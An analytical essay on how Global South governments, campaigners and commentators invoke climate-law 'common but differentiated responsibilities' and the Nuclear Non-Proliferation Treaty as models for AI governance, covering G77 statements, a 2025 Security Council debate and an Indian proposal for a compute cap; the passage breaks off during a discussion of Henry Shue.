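# Climate Equity and Nuclear Nonproliferation as Models in Global South Positions on AI Governance

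## What do the climate and nuclear treaties ask of different states?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has no worldwide treaty, so governments debating how to govern it often draw on treaties about other subjects. Speakers from developing countries repeatedly cite two examples. The climate agreements negotiated since 1992 rest on the idea that all states share the problem but owe different amounts towards solving it. Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most of the world gave up nuclear weapons, kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology and received a promise of disarmament talks. These speakers mostly use climate law as a model. They cite the NPT both as a model and as a grievance, because many of them think the exchange was unfair.

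The Global South is the usual name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. It is a political label, and these countries want different things. Saudi Arabia sells oil and the Maldives may lose much of their land to the sea, yet both belong to the Group of 77 (G77), the main negotiating coalition of developing countries at the UN. Seventy-seven states founded the group in 1964, and it now has more than 130 members and speaks as "the Group of 77 and China". The Non-Aligned Movement, which dates from 1961 and has about 120 members, is more active on nuclear questions. Its founders wanted to stay out of both Cold War blocs, and it still negotiates at NPT conferences for most of the developing states that have no nuclear weapons.

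The core of a modern AI system is a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training is the process in which computers adjust these parameters using a large body of data. Compute is the computing power needed to train a model and to run it afterwards. It comes from specialised chips in large data centres. These chips have a location and an owner, so a government can count them or block their sale more easily than it can block an idea. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary two years later. A developer can keep a model on its own servers and sell access to it, or publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. A model published this way is called open-weight, and nobody can recall it after its release.

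The UN's two AI bodies date from resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess the technology and its effects. According to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI modalities resolution count*, they serve in a personal capacity for three years and elect co-chairs from both developed and developing countries. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society, first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its purposes, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, are to discuss international cooperation and share good practice. One proposed theme is capacity-building, which means help with skills, institutions and infrastructure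 so that a country can use and govern a technology. Neither body can make binding rules, and no state has to act on the Panel's advice or the Dialogue's discussions. A July 2025 draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), also limited both bodies to the non-military domain. A state that wants duties for AI like those in the climate treaties or the NPT would have to negotiate them elsewhere.

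### Climate law: one problem, unequal duties

The phrase developing countries borrow most directly is "common but differentiated responsibilities" (CBDR). It means that all states share a duty to address a common problem, but how much each owes depends on its contribution to the problem and its means. Its best-known source is Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), a statement of principles without the force of a treaty. Principle 7 gives all states a duty to cooperate in protecting the Earth's ecosystem, and bases their differentiated responsibilities on their "different contributions to global environmental degradation". In it, the developed countries also acknowledge their responsibility in light of the pressures their societies place on the environment and the technologies and financial resources they command.

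Those two reasons are separate arguments. The argument from contribution is that whoever did more of the damage owes more of the repair. The argument from capability is based on a state's means, and it would hold even if nobody knew who had done the damage. The two do not always assign responsibility to the same countries. A small rich state with a clean economy owes little based on contribution and a good deal based on capability, while for a large, poor, coal-burning state it is closer to the reverse. A country's capability also rises and falls with its economy, whereas its past emissions still count whatever it does later.

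Historical responsibility is the claim that those who caused most of a problem in the past owe the most toward solving it. It is a strong version of the contribution argument, and Principle 7 only partly adopts it. The phrase "different contributions" can cover the past, but the developed countries' acknowledgement is in the present tense and refers to the pressures their societies place on the environment now.

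Negotiators had already put the idea into a binding treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992), which is dated 9 May 1992 and which states began signing at Rio that June. Under Article 3.1, the parties should protect the climate on the basis of equity and their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". The formula thus includes capability as well as responsibility, and the article concludes that developed countries should take the lead. Article 3.1 does not mention historical emissions. The parties note in the preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duties, that the largest share of historical and current emissions originated in developed countries.

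Article 4 of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change sets different duties for different groups of states. Under Article 4.1, every party must compile an inventory of its emissions and run a national programme on climate change. Article 4.2 also requires the parties in Annex I to adopt policies to limit their emissions, with the aim of returning to 1990 levels. Annex I lists developed countries together with Russia and other formerly communist states of Europe. Annex II is a shorter list that leaves out the formerly communist states. Under Article 4.3, Annex II countries must provide "new and additional" money to pay the agreed full cost of developing countries' reporting and the agreed full incremental cost of their climate measures, meaning the extra expense over what developing countries would have spent anyway. Article 4.5 also requires Annex II countries to take all practicable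 steps to promote, facilitate and finance access to clean technology.

Article 4.7 links the layers and matters for later arguments about AI. In it, the parties agreed that how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" how far developed countries carry out theirs on money and technology. They added that economic and social development and the eradication of poverty are the "first and overriding priorities" of developing countries. The "will depend on" clause is worded as a prediction but works as a condition in negotiation, because a government that received no help can cite it when others ask why it did so little. The later discussion of climate institutions covers how much the rich countries actually paid.

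Kyoto was the sharpest form of the division. Under Article 3.1 of the Kyoto Protocol of the United Nations (1997), the Annex I countries accepted binding limits, with a view to cutting their overall emissions by at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels in the years 2008 to 2012. Article 3.7 contains the calculation:

assigned amount = percentage in Annex B × emissions in 1990 × 5

Annex B lists the protocol's national targets, and the five is the number of years in the period. A country with a target of 92 per cent and emissions of 100 million tonnes in 1990 could emit 460 million tonnes over the period. If it emitted less, Article 3.13 allowed it to carry the difference forward.

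Developing countries, including China and India, had no such target. In Article 10, the drafters repeated the CBDR formula and added that they were not "introducing any new commitments" for parties outside Annex I. Those parties kept their general duties from 1992, with funding from the Annex II countries under Article 11.2. They could also host emission-cutting projects under the clean development mechanism of Article 12, and an Annex I country could count the certified reductions towards its own target. The US Senate had objected in advance to any treaty that set no emission limits for developing countries, and the United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

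The United Nations' *Paris Agreement* of December 2015 dropped the lists of countries in the 1992 annexes. It still refers to developed and developing countries but defines neither term. Article 4.2 requires every party to prepare a "nationally determined contribution", a target it sets for itself, and to take domestic measures aimed at meeting it. Under Article 4.9 each party must submit a new target every five years, and Article 4.3 creates the expectation that each will go beyond the last. The international lawyer Rajamani, in *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*, describes the duties on cutting emissions as binding obligations of conduct. A state must set a target and work towards it, but missing the target is not by itself a breach. The committee that oversees compliance under Article 15 must act in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way.

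Article 2.2 of the Paris Agreement changed the principle itself. It says the agreement is to reflect equity and CBDR "in the light of different national circumstances". The United States and China had used nearly the same words in a joint announcement the year before. A list made in 1992 fixes each country in the position it held that year, whereas the newer wording lets others expect more of a country as it grows richer, without anyone having to amend an annex. It also gives every government, including a rich one, some room to plead its own circumstances. Somebody who cites "CBDR" as a model for AI may have either Kyoto or Paris in mind, and these would lead to quite different treaties.

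In all of these texts the principle has three practical effects. The most obvious is that some states have lighter duties. Kyoto's exemption is the extreme case. Article 13.2 of the Paris Agreement is milder, allowing flexibility in reporting to developing countries that need it in light of their capacities. Principle 11 of the Rio Declaration gives a general reason for such treatment, which is that standards suited to some countries may impose unwarranted economic and social costs on others. Governments now often make this point by appealing to "policy space", a government's freedom to choose its own rules and development path under international agreements.

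Differentiation can also mean that some states take on a duty later than others. Article 4.1 of the Paris Agreement recognises that emissions will take longer to peak in developing countries. Under Article 4.4, developed countries should already have absolute targets for their whole economies, while the others "are encouraged to move over time" towards economy-wide targets. In 1997 it was hard to tell whether developing countries had obtained a postponement or a permanent exemption.

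Developed countries must also provide finance under Article 9.1, and Article 9.2 encourages other countries, including newer donors, to do so voluntarily. Articles 10 and 11 deal with technology and capacity-building. The principle's two grounds give this help different meanings. If it rests on contribution, it looks like compensation that the recipient is owed, but if it rests on capability, a donor can pay without admitting that it owes anything.

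### The NPT, article by article

States signed the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* in London, Moscow and Washington on 1 July 1968. It divides its parties into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states, and readers need to know which group gives something and which receives it to understand nearly every article.

Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. They also undertake not to assist, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. This benefits everyone who prefers a world with fewer nuclear powers, including the nuclear powers themselves. They give up little under the article. They may continue building weapons, and because the ban on assistance covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states, it does not stop them from helping one another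 with designs.

Article II contains the matching promise by the non-nuclear-weapon states, which is the large concession. They undertake not to receive nuclear weapons, make or otherwise acquire them, or seek or accept help in making them. Unlike Article 4.7 of the climate convention, Article II has no wording under which their commitment "will depend" on what the nuclear-weapon states deliver. Their formal way out is Article X.1, which permits a state to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

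Article III also requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The safeguards cover all such material in all of these states' peaceful nuclear activities. The article does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept any inspection. Under Article III.2, no party, whether or not it has nuclear weapons, may provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing, using or producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under safeguards. This rule is the treaty's own basis for export controls, which are national or coordinated limits on selling sensitive technology abroad. To protect buyers, Article III.3 requires that safeguards avoid hampering economic or technological development.

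Article IV sets out the first benefits that non-nuclear-weapon states get in return. Its first paragraph protects the same "inalienable right" for all parties to study, produce and use nuclear energy peacefully, within the limits set by Articles I and II. This right mainly protects states against interference and does not itself provide them with nuclear technology. The second paragraph comes closer to a promise of help, since all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Parties "in a position to do so" must also cooperate in further developing peaceful uses, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas.

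The NPT's duty to assist other states is weaker than the climate convention's. The treaty does not list countries that must pay or require anyone to cover full incremental costs, and nobody decides which parties are in a position to help. Its only rule about price is in Article V, on the peaceful use of nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. Non-nuclear-weapon states were to receive the benefits at a charge "as low as possible" that excluded the cost of research and development. The practice never took hold and the article has no practical effect today, but it is a rare example of a security treaty regulating what the owners of a dangerous technology may charge for it.

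The non-nuclear-weapon states also received Article VI. In it, "Each of the Parties" undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. This is weaker and broader than a promise by the nuclear powers to disarm, which is how people often describe it. The duty is only to negotiate, with no deadline for disarmament and no inspectors, and it falls on Brazil as well as the United States, although only states with arsenals have nuclear weapons to give up. By contrast, Article II bound a state in full from the day it joined, and Article III.4 set a timetable in days and months for the IAEA agreements that would follow.

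Article IX.3 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China, which first tested in 1964, are the only states that qualify. India has never joined the treaty. It exploded its first device in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up all its nuclear weapons.

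Some developing countries were uneasy about the treaty from the beginning. When the General Assembly voted on the text in 1968, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it and 21 states abstained, including India, Brazil, Argentina and Algeria, according to the roll call the IAEA printed with the treaty. Eighteen of the 21 were countries in Africa, Asia or Latin America, and the others were France, Portugal and Spain. Most developing countries voted in favour, however, so the vote does not show that the Global South as a whole rejected the exchange.

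Non-nuclear-weapon states gave up a source of leverage on 11 May 1995, when the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. Article X.2 had set an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. The parties have met to review the treaty since then, but they no longer have to settle complaints with an expiry date approaching.

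### A list and a date

Both regimes deliberately treat states unequally. Climate law groups them by level of development, while the NPT groups them by whether they had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Countries in the same group under one regime can therefore be in different groups under the other.

| Country | Climate convention | NPT |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Annex I and Annex II: cuts emissions and pays | Nuclear-weapon state |
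| Russia | Annex I only: cuts emissions | Nuclear-weapon state |
| Japan | Annex I and Annex II: cuts emissions and pays | Non-nuclear-weapon state |
| China | On neither list | Nuclear-weapon state |
| Brazil | On neither list | Non-nuclear-weapon state |
| South Korea | On neither list | Non-nuclear-weapon state |
| India | On neither list | Not a party |

China is the only country with the lighter obligations under both treaties. It had no Kyoto target because it was outside Annex I, and it is one of the states allowed to keep nuclear weapons. It can therefore side with the G77 easily on climate finance, but less easily on disarmament under Article VI.

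South Korea shows the weakness of a list, since it has grown rich without ever being moved onto one. A country's status can change, though. Article 4.2(f) of the United Nations climate convention lets the parties amend the annexes with the approval of the country concerned, and Article 4.2(g) lets a country outside Annex I volunteer for its duties. Six countries joined Annex I in 1998, and Turkey left Annex II in 2002. The NPT has no similar procedure for changing its cutoff date. The parties would have to amend the treaty, which under Article VIII.2 requires a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state, so any of the five can keep the group closed.

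The two treaties also place the heavier duties on opposite groups of states. Climate law places them on the states that went furthest in burning fossil fuels, which must also help pay other states' costs. The NPT lets the states that went furthest in building nuclear weapons keep them without compulsory inspection, and places the heavier duties on states that never started building them. A government that invokes both treaties in the same speech about AI is asking for the climate arrangement and warning against the nuclear one, unless it wants only the NPT's right of access. It can take that right from Article IV without accepting the cutoff date in Article IX.

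## Who borrows from these treaties when speaking about AI, and in what words?

In four speeches about the UN's Global Dialogue between September 2025 and July 2026, the G77 asked for money, technology and the freedom to set national rules, but mentioned neither CBDR nor the NPT. It named CBDR in December 2025, at a UN meeting about digital policy in general, but only to complain that the agreed text lacked it. Campaigners and newspaper columnists refer to the treaties more directly, perhaps because they don't have to negotiate the ones they propose.

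Naming a precedent commits a speaker to more than using similar wording does. A government that cites CBDR has to be ready to explain who owes what, and whether it means the Kyoto or the Paris version. If it only asks for technology transfer, it has much less to explain and may not be thinking of climate law at all. Developing countries were already demanding technology transfer in 1974, when they pressed the General Assembly for a "New International Economic Order", eighteen years before the Rio Declaration. Language that resembles the NPT's may also come from elsewhere. Article IV protects peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", but trade negotiators have used that kind of wording since the 1940s, so a delegate who wants "non-discriminatory" access to AI may have either in mind, or neither.

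### What the G77 asks for

Uruguay delivered the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. It called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and argued that whether developing countries benefit will depend on whether they have the infrastructure, skills, financing, technology and policy space to take part.

Uruguay then said the group wanted capacity-building to become a permanent part of international cooperation, rather than the isolated training courses it often consists of now. It should include technology transfer and reach universities, research centres and regulators. The group also wanted financing to become "an integral component" of AI governance, and pointed to a report by the UN Secretary-General on voluntary ways of raising the money. It wanted the Dialogue to help countries find partners and expertise, and the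 UN's AI bodies to work together more closely.

In its Geneva speech, the G77 used the word "voluntary" and did not say who should pay, so a rich country could have agreed with the whole speech and paid nothing. Article 4.3 of the climate convention, by contrast, requires a listed group of rich countries to provide "new and additional" money.

Two of Uruguay's phrases come closer to climate law. Uruguay asked for respect for "national circumstances", words that also appear in Article 2.2 of the Paris Agreement. It also accepted that transparency, accountability and human oversight are essential, but said that they "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that all countries can apply them. This resembles the clause in the 1992 convention under which the efforts of developing countries "will depend on" the help they receive. Uruguay's wording is milder, since it did not suggest that any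 country would hold back without the support. Both phrases are common enough in UN diplomacy that neither proves Uruguay borrowed from the climate treaties.

In Geneva, the G77 cited the Scientific Panel's first preliminary report, which had just been published. The group said the report confirmed that AI capabilities, computing infrastructure, data, models and expertise remain highly concentrated. That finding supports an argument from capability much more than an argument from contribution, which requires showing a harm and who caused it.

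The three earlier speeches differ in how directly they refer to rich countries. Iraq delivered the first, the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), at the launch of the Dialogue on 25 September 2025. The group asked for capacity-building, affordable financing and technology transfer, and hoped that impartial scientific advice would help developing countries move towards "technological autonomy". The G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), delivered at the first consultations on the Dialogue on 13 January 2026, requested financing, capacity-building and technology transfer "in particular from developed to developing countries". This speech comes closest to CBDR because it identifies who should give and who should receive. The group did not explain whether developed countries should give because they had done harm or because they could afford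 it.

By 8 May the group was also complaining about restrictions. At a preparatory session in New York, Uruguay delivered another G77 statement, the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which asked for access to data, computing resources and models that is "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory". It warned that measures restricting technology flows could widen the AI divide, and said mildly that they "must be carefully examined". Uruguay named no country, but American export controls on advanced chips are the obvious example.

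The group had used stronger language before, in its input to the discussions on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in September 2024. The G77 wanted a guarantee that nobody would restrict developing countries' access to digital equipment and technology. It proposed a dedicated international mechanism for technology transfer and called on developed countries to give more assistance. It also asked for a framework that would offer "preferential access for developing countries to relevant advanced technologies" and end discriminatory restrictions. These two requests are consistent if one thinks that unequal countries need unequal rules, which is the idea behind CBDR, but the group did not name the principle there. AI was not its main concern, and it asked only that the compact explore norms for AI, with developing countries taking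 part and getting help to do so.

### The missing phrase of December 2025

The World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit on the internet and development, met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Governments spent much of 2025 on a twenty-year review of its results, known as WSIS+20. The General Assembly adopted the outcome by consensus on 17 December as resolution 80/173, according to the *WSIS+20 Review* by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Consensus means that no state insists on a vote, but delegations can still state their objections.

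Speaking for the G77, Iraq regretted "the absence of an explicit mention" of the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), according to the unofficial transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025). It described the principle as well established in the UN system and especially relevant to digital change. It argued that the omission weakened the development side of the text and overlooked "structural disparities in capacities and resources among countries".

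The group's entire reasoning is in that last phrase, and it is about capability. Iraq did not mention history or accuse anyone of having caused the digital divide. The G77 does make the historical argument when discussing development as a whole. In comments on a draft declaration about the 2030 Agenda, the UN's programme of development goals, it asked for a clear reference to the Rio principles, including CBDR, on grounds of equity and "historical responsibilities". When the group turned to digital technology, it used the same principle but left out the historical justification.

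Even the December complaint was only partly about AI, because WSIS covers everything from rural phone networks to online libraries. The outcome did set up a fellowship programme to train government officials in AI, and Iraq regretted that the final text did not include a report the group had requested on how automation and AI affect employment. But the G77's clearest use of CBDR in this field is a statement about digital policy, made after the text was settled.

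Iraq said the group had also hoped for more ambition on financial mechanisms. Global Partners Digital (2025), a policy organisation that took part in the review, lists financing among the issues that negotiators found hardest to settle in the final stages. The group obtained an internal UN task force, which, according to the ITU, is due to report to the Commission on Science and Technology for Development in 2027. Iraq urged the task force to produce something concrete.

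G77 members did not all give the group's complaint the same weight. Nigeria formally aligned itself with Iraq's statement. India said the outcome brought "important, if limited, gains for the global south" and joined the consensus. Argentina, also a member, distanced itself from the 2030 Agenda and the Global Digital Compact altogether. A G77 statement is a position its members could agree to have read out, and some may care very little about a given line.

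Iraq did not say who had opposed CBDR. The United States raised serious objections that afternoon, and opposed references to the Global Digital Compact and even to the Scientific Panel on AI, but this does not show that it blocked the phrase.

It is also hard to say why the G77 regretted the loss of CBDR in December but left it out of its AI speeches before and after. A change of chair cannot be the whole explanation, since Iraq delivered both the December statement and the September 2025 speech, which omits the phrase. The kind of meeting probably mattered more. In December the Assembly was adopting a text, and a group that wants a phrase in the next text has good reason to put its regret on the record. The Geneva Dialogue cannot make rules, so the group had less to gain by insisting there. China may be another reason, because the G77 also speaks in its name and CBDR for AI would raise the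 question of which countries owe the most.

### Campaigners and the Secretary-General

Three days before the Geneva meeting opened, two civil-society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, published *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). They asked governments to "Apply the Common But Differentiated Responsibilities (CBDR) principle in international AI cooperation". They also called for an end to "AI extractivism", action against corporate impunity, fairer data governance and investment in public computing power for the whole world.

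The two networks gave reasons that the G77 had left out. They argued that AI depends on poorly paid people who prepare training data, and on minerals, land, energy and water, much of which comes from the South. They called the result "neocolonial". This is an argument from contribution, in which some parties grew rich through a process that harmed others. It is much closer to historical responsibility than anything Iraq or Uruguay said, and it concerns present business as well as the past.

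The campaigners blamed a handful of American and Chinese corporations, which they said dominate AI and control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity. In its May speech, the G77 had described the countries and corporations in control as "mainly from the North". The campaigners thus include Chinese companies among those that should answer for the damage, whereas in G77 statements China appears beside the countries asking for help. CBDR divides duties among states, but the campaigners' complaint is mostly about companies, so applying it would require deciding how far the United States or China must answer for what its companies do.

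IT for Change, an Indian organisation that works on technology and social justice, made a similar case at the December review. Digital Watch reported that the organisation's speaker described a worker in India who wears a head-mounted camera while folding hand towels hundreds of times a day to produce training data for an AI system. The organisation called for redistributive justice, an international AI constitution and a mechanism for assessing new technology. It shares much of the joint statement's reasoning, but an AI constitution would go much further than a clause on CBDR.

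UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the most prominent comparison between AI and climate change in September 2026, when leaders gathered for the General Assembly. *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes him as saying that the two "are not separate crises" and belong to "the story of power". He wanted developing countries to have an equal voice on both and urged countries to act together.

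An equal voice is a different demand from CBDR. It would give every country the same claim to take part in a decision, whereas CBDR gives countries different duties once the decision is made. A government could have an equal vote on a rule that binds everyone identically. Guterres was comparing the politics of the two problems, in which a few countries hold most of the power and many others live with the results. He did not propose copying any part of the climate treaties in the remarks Reuters quoted.

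Leaders from the Global South who spoke that month also focused on having a say in AI governance. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo told the Security Council that developing countries must not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or recipients of standards they had little part in writing. The prime minister of Belize warned of dependence on foreign technology and rules. Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the General Assembly debate, counted 128 delegations that raised AI, up from five four years earlier.

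Comparing AI to climate change can also weaken the case for acting on AI among listeners who share President Trump's view of climate policy. He told the same gathering that the people who had predicted disaster from global warming were now predicting that AI would kill everyone, and he dismissed both warnings.

### Nuclear language at the Security Council

Nuclear arms control came up at the Security Council's open debate on AI on 24 September 2025. The transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) comes from speech-recognition software and is not an official record, so the exact wording is less certain than the substance.

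Three speakers used nuclear control as a precedent. Guterres said that the world had risen to the challenge of dangerous technologies before, "from nuclear arms control to aviation safety", by agreeing on rules and building institutions. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, wanted technology for verifying AI agreements, like the technology used for nuclear ones, because countries may not trust each other. The prime minister of Greece compared the institutions that AI needs with those that earlier generations built for nuclear energy and nuclear weapons. All three argued that governments can control a dangerous technology if they try. None discussed what the non-nuclear-weapon states gave up under the NPT or what they received in return.

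None of these speakers represented a developing country. Somalia, Algeria, Guyana, Panama, Sierra Leone, Pakistan, Yemen and Fiji all spoke in the debate, as did China, but none offered the NPT or nuclear arms control as a model for AI. This suggests that developing states seldom cite the NPT as a model, but one debate is a small sample, and countries with nuclear histories of their own, such as India, Brazil and South Africa, may well use the comparison elsewhere. The silence is understandable, since governments that regard the NPT as an unfair exchange have little reason to recommend another one, and comparing AI to nuclear weapons does not help those that want access to it.

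Pakistan's speech comes closest to the old nuclear complaint. Its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, set out seven principles, the fifth of which was that AI "must not become a tool of coercion or technological monopoly". Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* (2025) quotes the same words from Pakistan's state news agency, so the automatic transcript is probably right here. Asif also said that developing countries must have "the capacity, access, and voice" to shape AI governance, and that attempts to monopolise strategic advantage would fail.

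He also wanted a ban on military AI that operates without meaningful human control, and commitments from states to avoid destabilising uses. The NPT has roughly the same combination of restraint on weapons and access for developing countries, but he did not mention the treaty. It would have been an awkward example for him, because Pakistan has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT. In the same speech he said that one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another when India and Pakistan fought that May.

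The G77 had already complained about monopoly, but in information technology rather than nuclear technology. Its input to the Global Digital Compact asked that states with a monopoly in information technology not use it for the "containment and suppression" of other countries' development. *Zero Draft* (2025), from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), includes a marked-up copy that shows the G77 proposing almost the same sentence during the WSIS+20 talks. In both texts, the sentence appears next to a demand to end unilateral sanctions. Pakistan's phrase fits this history of arguments about sanctions and trade at least as well as it fits the NPT.

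Digital Watch reports that Iran complained at the December review that the outcome did not protect developing countries from "technological denial". Officials in several countries have long used similar language about nuclear export controls, and Iran has been under sanctions over its nuclear programme for much of this century. Here too the immediate subject was sanctions, and Iran did not mention the NPT.

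China's speech at the Security Council has more nuclear vocabulary than Pakistan's. Its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, asked for a "fair and non-discriminatory environment" for technology and objected to "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American officials' description of their chip controls. He also listed peaceful use among the "fundamental principles" for AI. This language is close to Article IV of the NPT. China, however, is one of the five nuclear-weapon states, and Article IV was meant to reassure the states outside that group. Russia, another of the five, complained that a "restricted group of countries" was deciding which uses of AI are responsible. For decades non-aligned states have made a very similar complaint about the nuclear-weapon states, including Russia.

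The African speakers drew mostly on colonial history. Sierra Leone's foreign minister recalled the ships that carried enslaved Africans and the gunpowder that killed Africans in later centuries. Algeria's foreign minister said that colonisation had made the continent miss the industrial revolution, and that Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for new technologies. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". These comparisons explain, without invoking a treaty, why the speakers distrust a technology that others own. They also support broader claims than either the climate or the nuclear precedent does, since a colonial grievance can justify demands for compensation, for control over data or to be left alone.

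### Indian commentators

Some Indian writers do name the NPT. The Pioneer's *Global AI framework*, a column in a New Delhi newspaper, calls for a global framework for AI "akin to" the NPT or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. The writer argues that a few technocrats and corporations now steer AI, and cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warning of risks to human existence. But the NPT forbids states to do certain things, while the climate panel only reviews research, so a government could accept one model and refuse the other.

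*India's AI Gambit*, an essay in the Indian business publication Founding Fuel, proposes in more detail that India rally the Global South behind an agreement to cap computing power. No developer could use more than 10^28 floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a chip performs, to train a model. Running models would have a separate limit of 10^21. Experts would first have to validate the figures, and auditors would check that developers kept to them. The cap would last ten years at first, with reviews every five.

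The author calls this an "inverse" NPT, and the numbers explain the name. The training cap is 100,000 times what India's existing language models use, so those models took about

10^28 ÷ 100,000 = 10^23 operations.

Growing by a factor of 100,000 takes between 16 and 17 doublings, so an Indian developer could double the size of its training runs about every seven months for ten years before reaching the cap. Money, energy, chips and skilled people would stop that growth much sooner, as the essay's author expects. The NPT mainly restricted countries without nuclear weapons and let five others keep theirs, whereas this cap would in practice restrict only the leading developers. It would need no list of countries or cutoff date, since everyone would have the same limit.

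This design is clever but has an obvious weakness. The leading developers would be giving up their lead in exchange for the Global South giving up something it cannot yet do. The nuclear powers of 1968 could accept the NPT partly because they kept their weapons.

There is less evidence for the other Indian reading, in which nuclear history is a warning about being denied technology, although supplier countries did tighten nuclear export controls after India's 1974 test. *The Bhabha Blueprint* (2026) is a column whose title refers to Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded India's nuclear programme. It predicts that export controls, "non-proliferation norms" and industrial subsidies will spread as the United States and China compete. Written before the New Delhi AI summit, it advises India to build up computing capacity, research and skills, and to deepen partnerships, especially with the United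 States. The writer seems to expect restrictions and to want India to prepare for them with American help more than protest about them at the UN. The column circulates in a blog repost of uncertain origin, so it deserves less weight than a signed article. None of these writers speaks for the Indian government.

### The record by date

The third column of the table separates precedents that a speaker named from wording that only resembles one.

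| Date | Speaker | Precedent named or implied | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before September 2024 | G77, on the Global Digital Compact | None named; preferential access resembles CBDR | Technology transfer, no restrictions on access |
| c. 2025 | Columnist in The Pioneer | NPT and climate science panel named | A global framework for AI |
| c. 2025 | Essayist in Founding Fuel | NPT named, as something to invert | A cap on computing power |
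| 24 September 2025 | Guterres, Security Council | Nuclear arms control named | Rules and institutions for AI |
| 24 September 2025 | Pakistan, Security Council | None named; "technological monopoly" resembles the complaint about the NPT | Access and a voice, limits on military AI |
| 24 September 2025 | China, Security Council | None named; "peaceful use" resembles NPT Article IV | Non-discriminatory access, an end to technology barriers |
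| 25 September 2025 | G77, launch of the Dialogue | None | Capacity-building, financing, technology transfer |
| 17 December 2025 | G77, WSIS+20 | CBDR named | Recognition of unequal capacities, stronger financing |
| 13 January 2026 | G77, first consultations | None named; transfers from developed countries resemble CBDR | Financing, capacity-building, technology transfer |
| February 2026 | Columnist, *The Bhabha Blueprint* | Nuclear history and non-proliferation norms named | National capability, partnership with the United States |
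| 8 May 2026 | G77, preparatory session | None named; "non-discriminatory" resembles NPT Article IV or trade law | Access to data, computing power and models |
| 3 July 2026 | Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance | CBDR named | CBDR in AI cooperation, public computing power |
| 6–7 July 2026 | G77, Geneva Dialogue | None named; "national circumstances" resembles the Paris Agreement | Voluntary financing, technology transfer, policy space |
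| September 2026 | Guterres, General Assembly | Climate crisis named | An equal voice for developing countries |

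## Does the argument from past responsibility carry over to AI?

The argument from past responsibility mostly does not carry over to the risk of an AI catastrophe, because nobody can yet say what harm a country has done, or how much. It fits present grievances better, such as companies taking data without paying, and it applies unchanged to the carbon dioxide from powering data centres. Rich countries' ability to pay can instead justify much of what developing countries want on AI. The G77 itself relied on unequal capacity when it regretted the loss of CBDR in December 2025.

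### Who caused it, who can pay, who gained

The philosophers Henry Shue and Simon Caney have both tried to work out who should pay for climate change. In *Global environment and international inequality*, Shue starts from the rule that children should clean up their own mess. He argues that a party that has gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent should carry extra burdens in future, at least large enough to cancel the advantage. He also argues that when several parties are all bound to contribute to a common effort, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. His third principle is that everyone should have a guaranteed minimum, so that nobody who lacks the essentials has to make sacrifices for a problem that mainly worries the rich. He thinks all three principles imply that the wealthy industrialised states should bear the costs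 at first.

Shue uses benefit to answer people who say they are not to blame for their grandparents' emissions, not as a separate reason for paying. A child born in Belgium in 1975 had far better prospects than one born in Bangladesh that year, largely because Belgium had industrialised, and Shue thinks such gains carry responsibilities.

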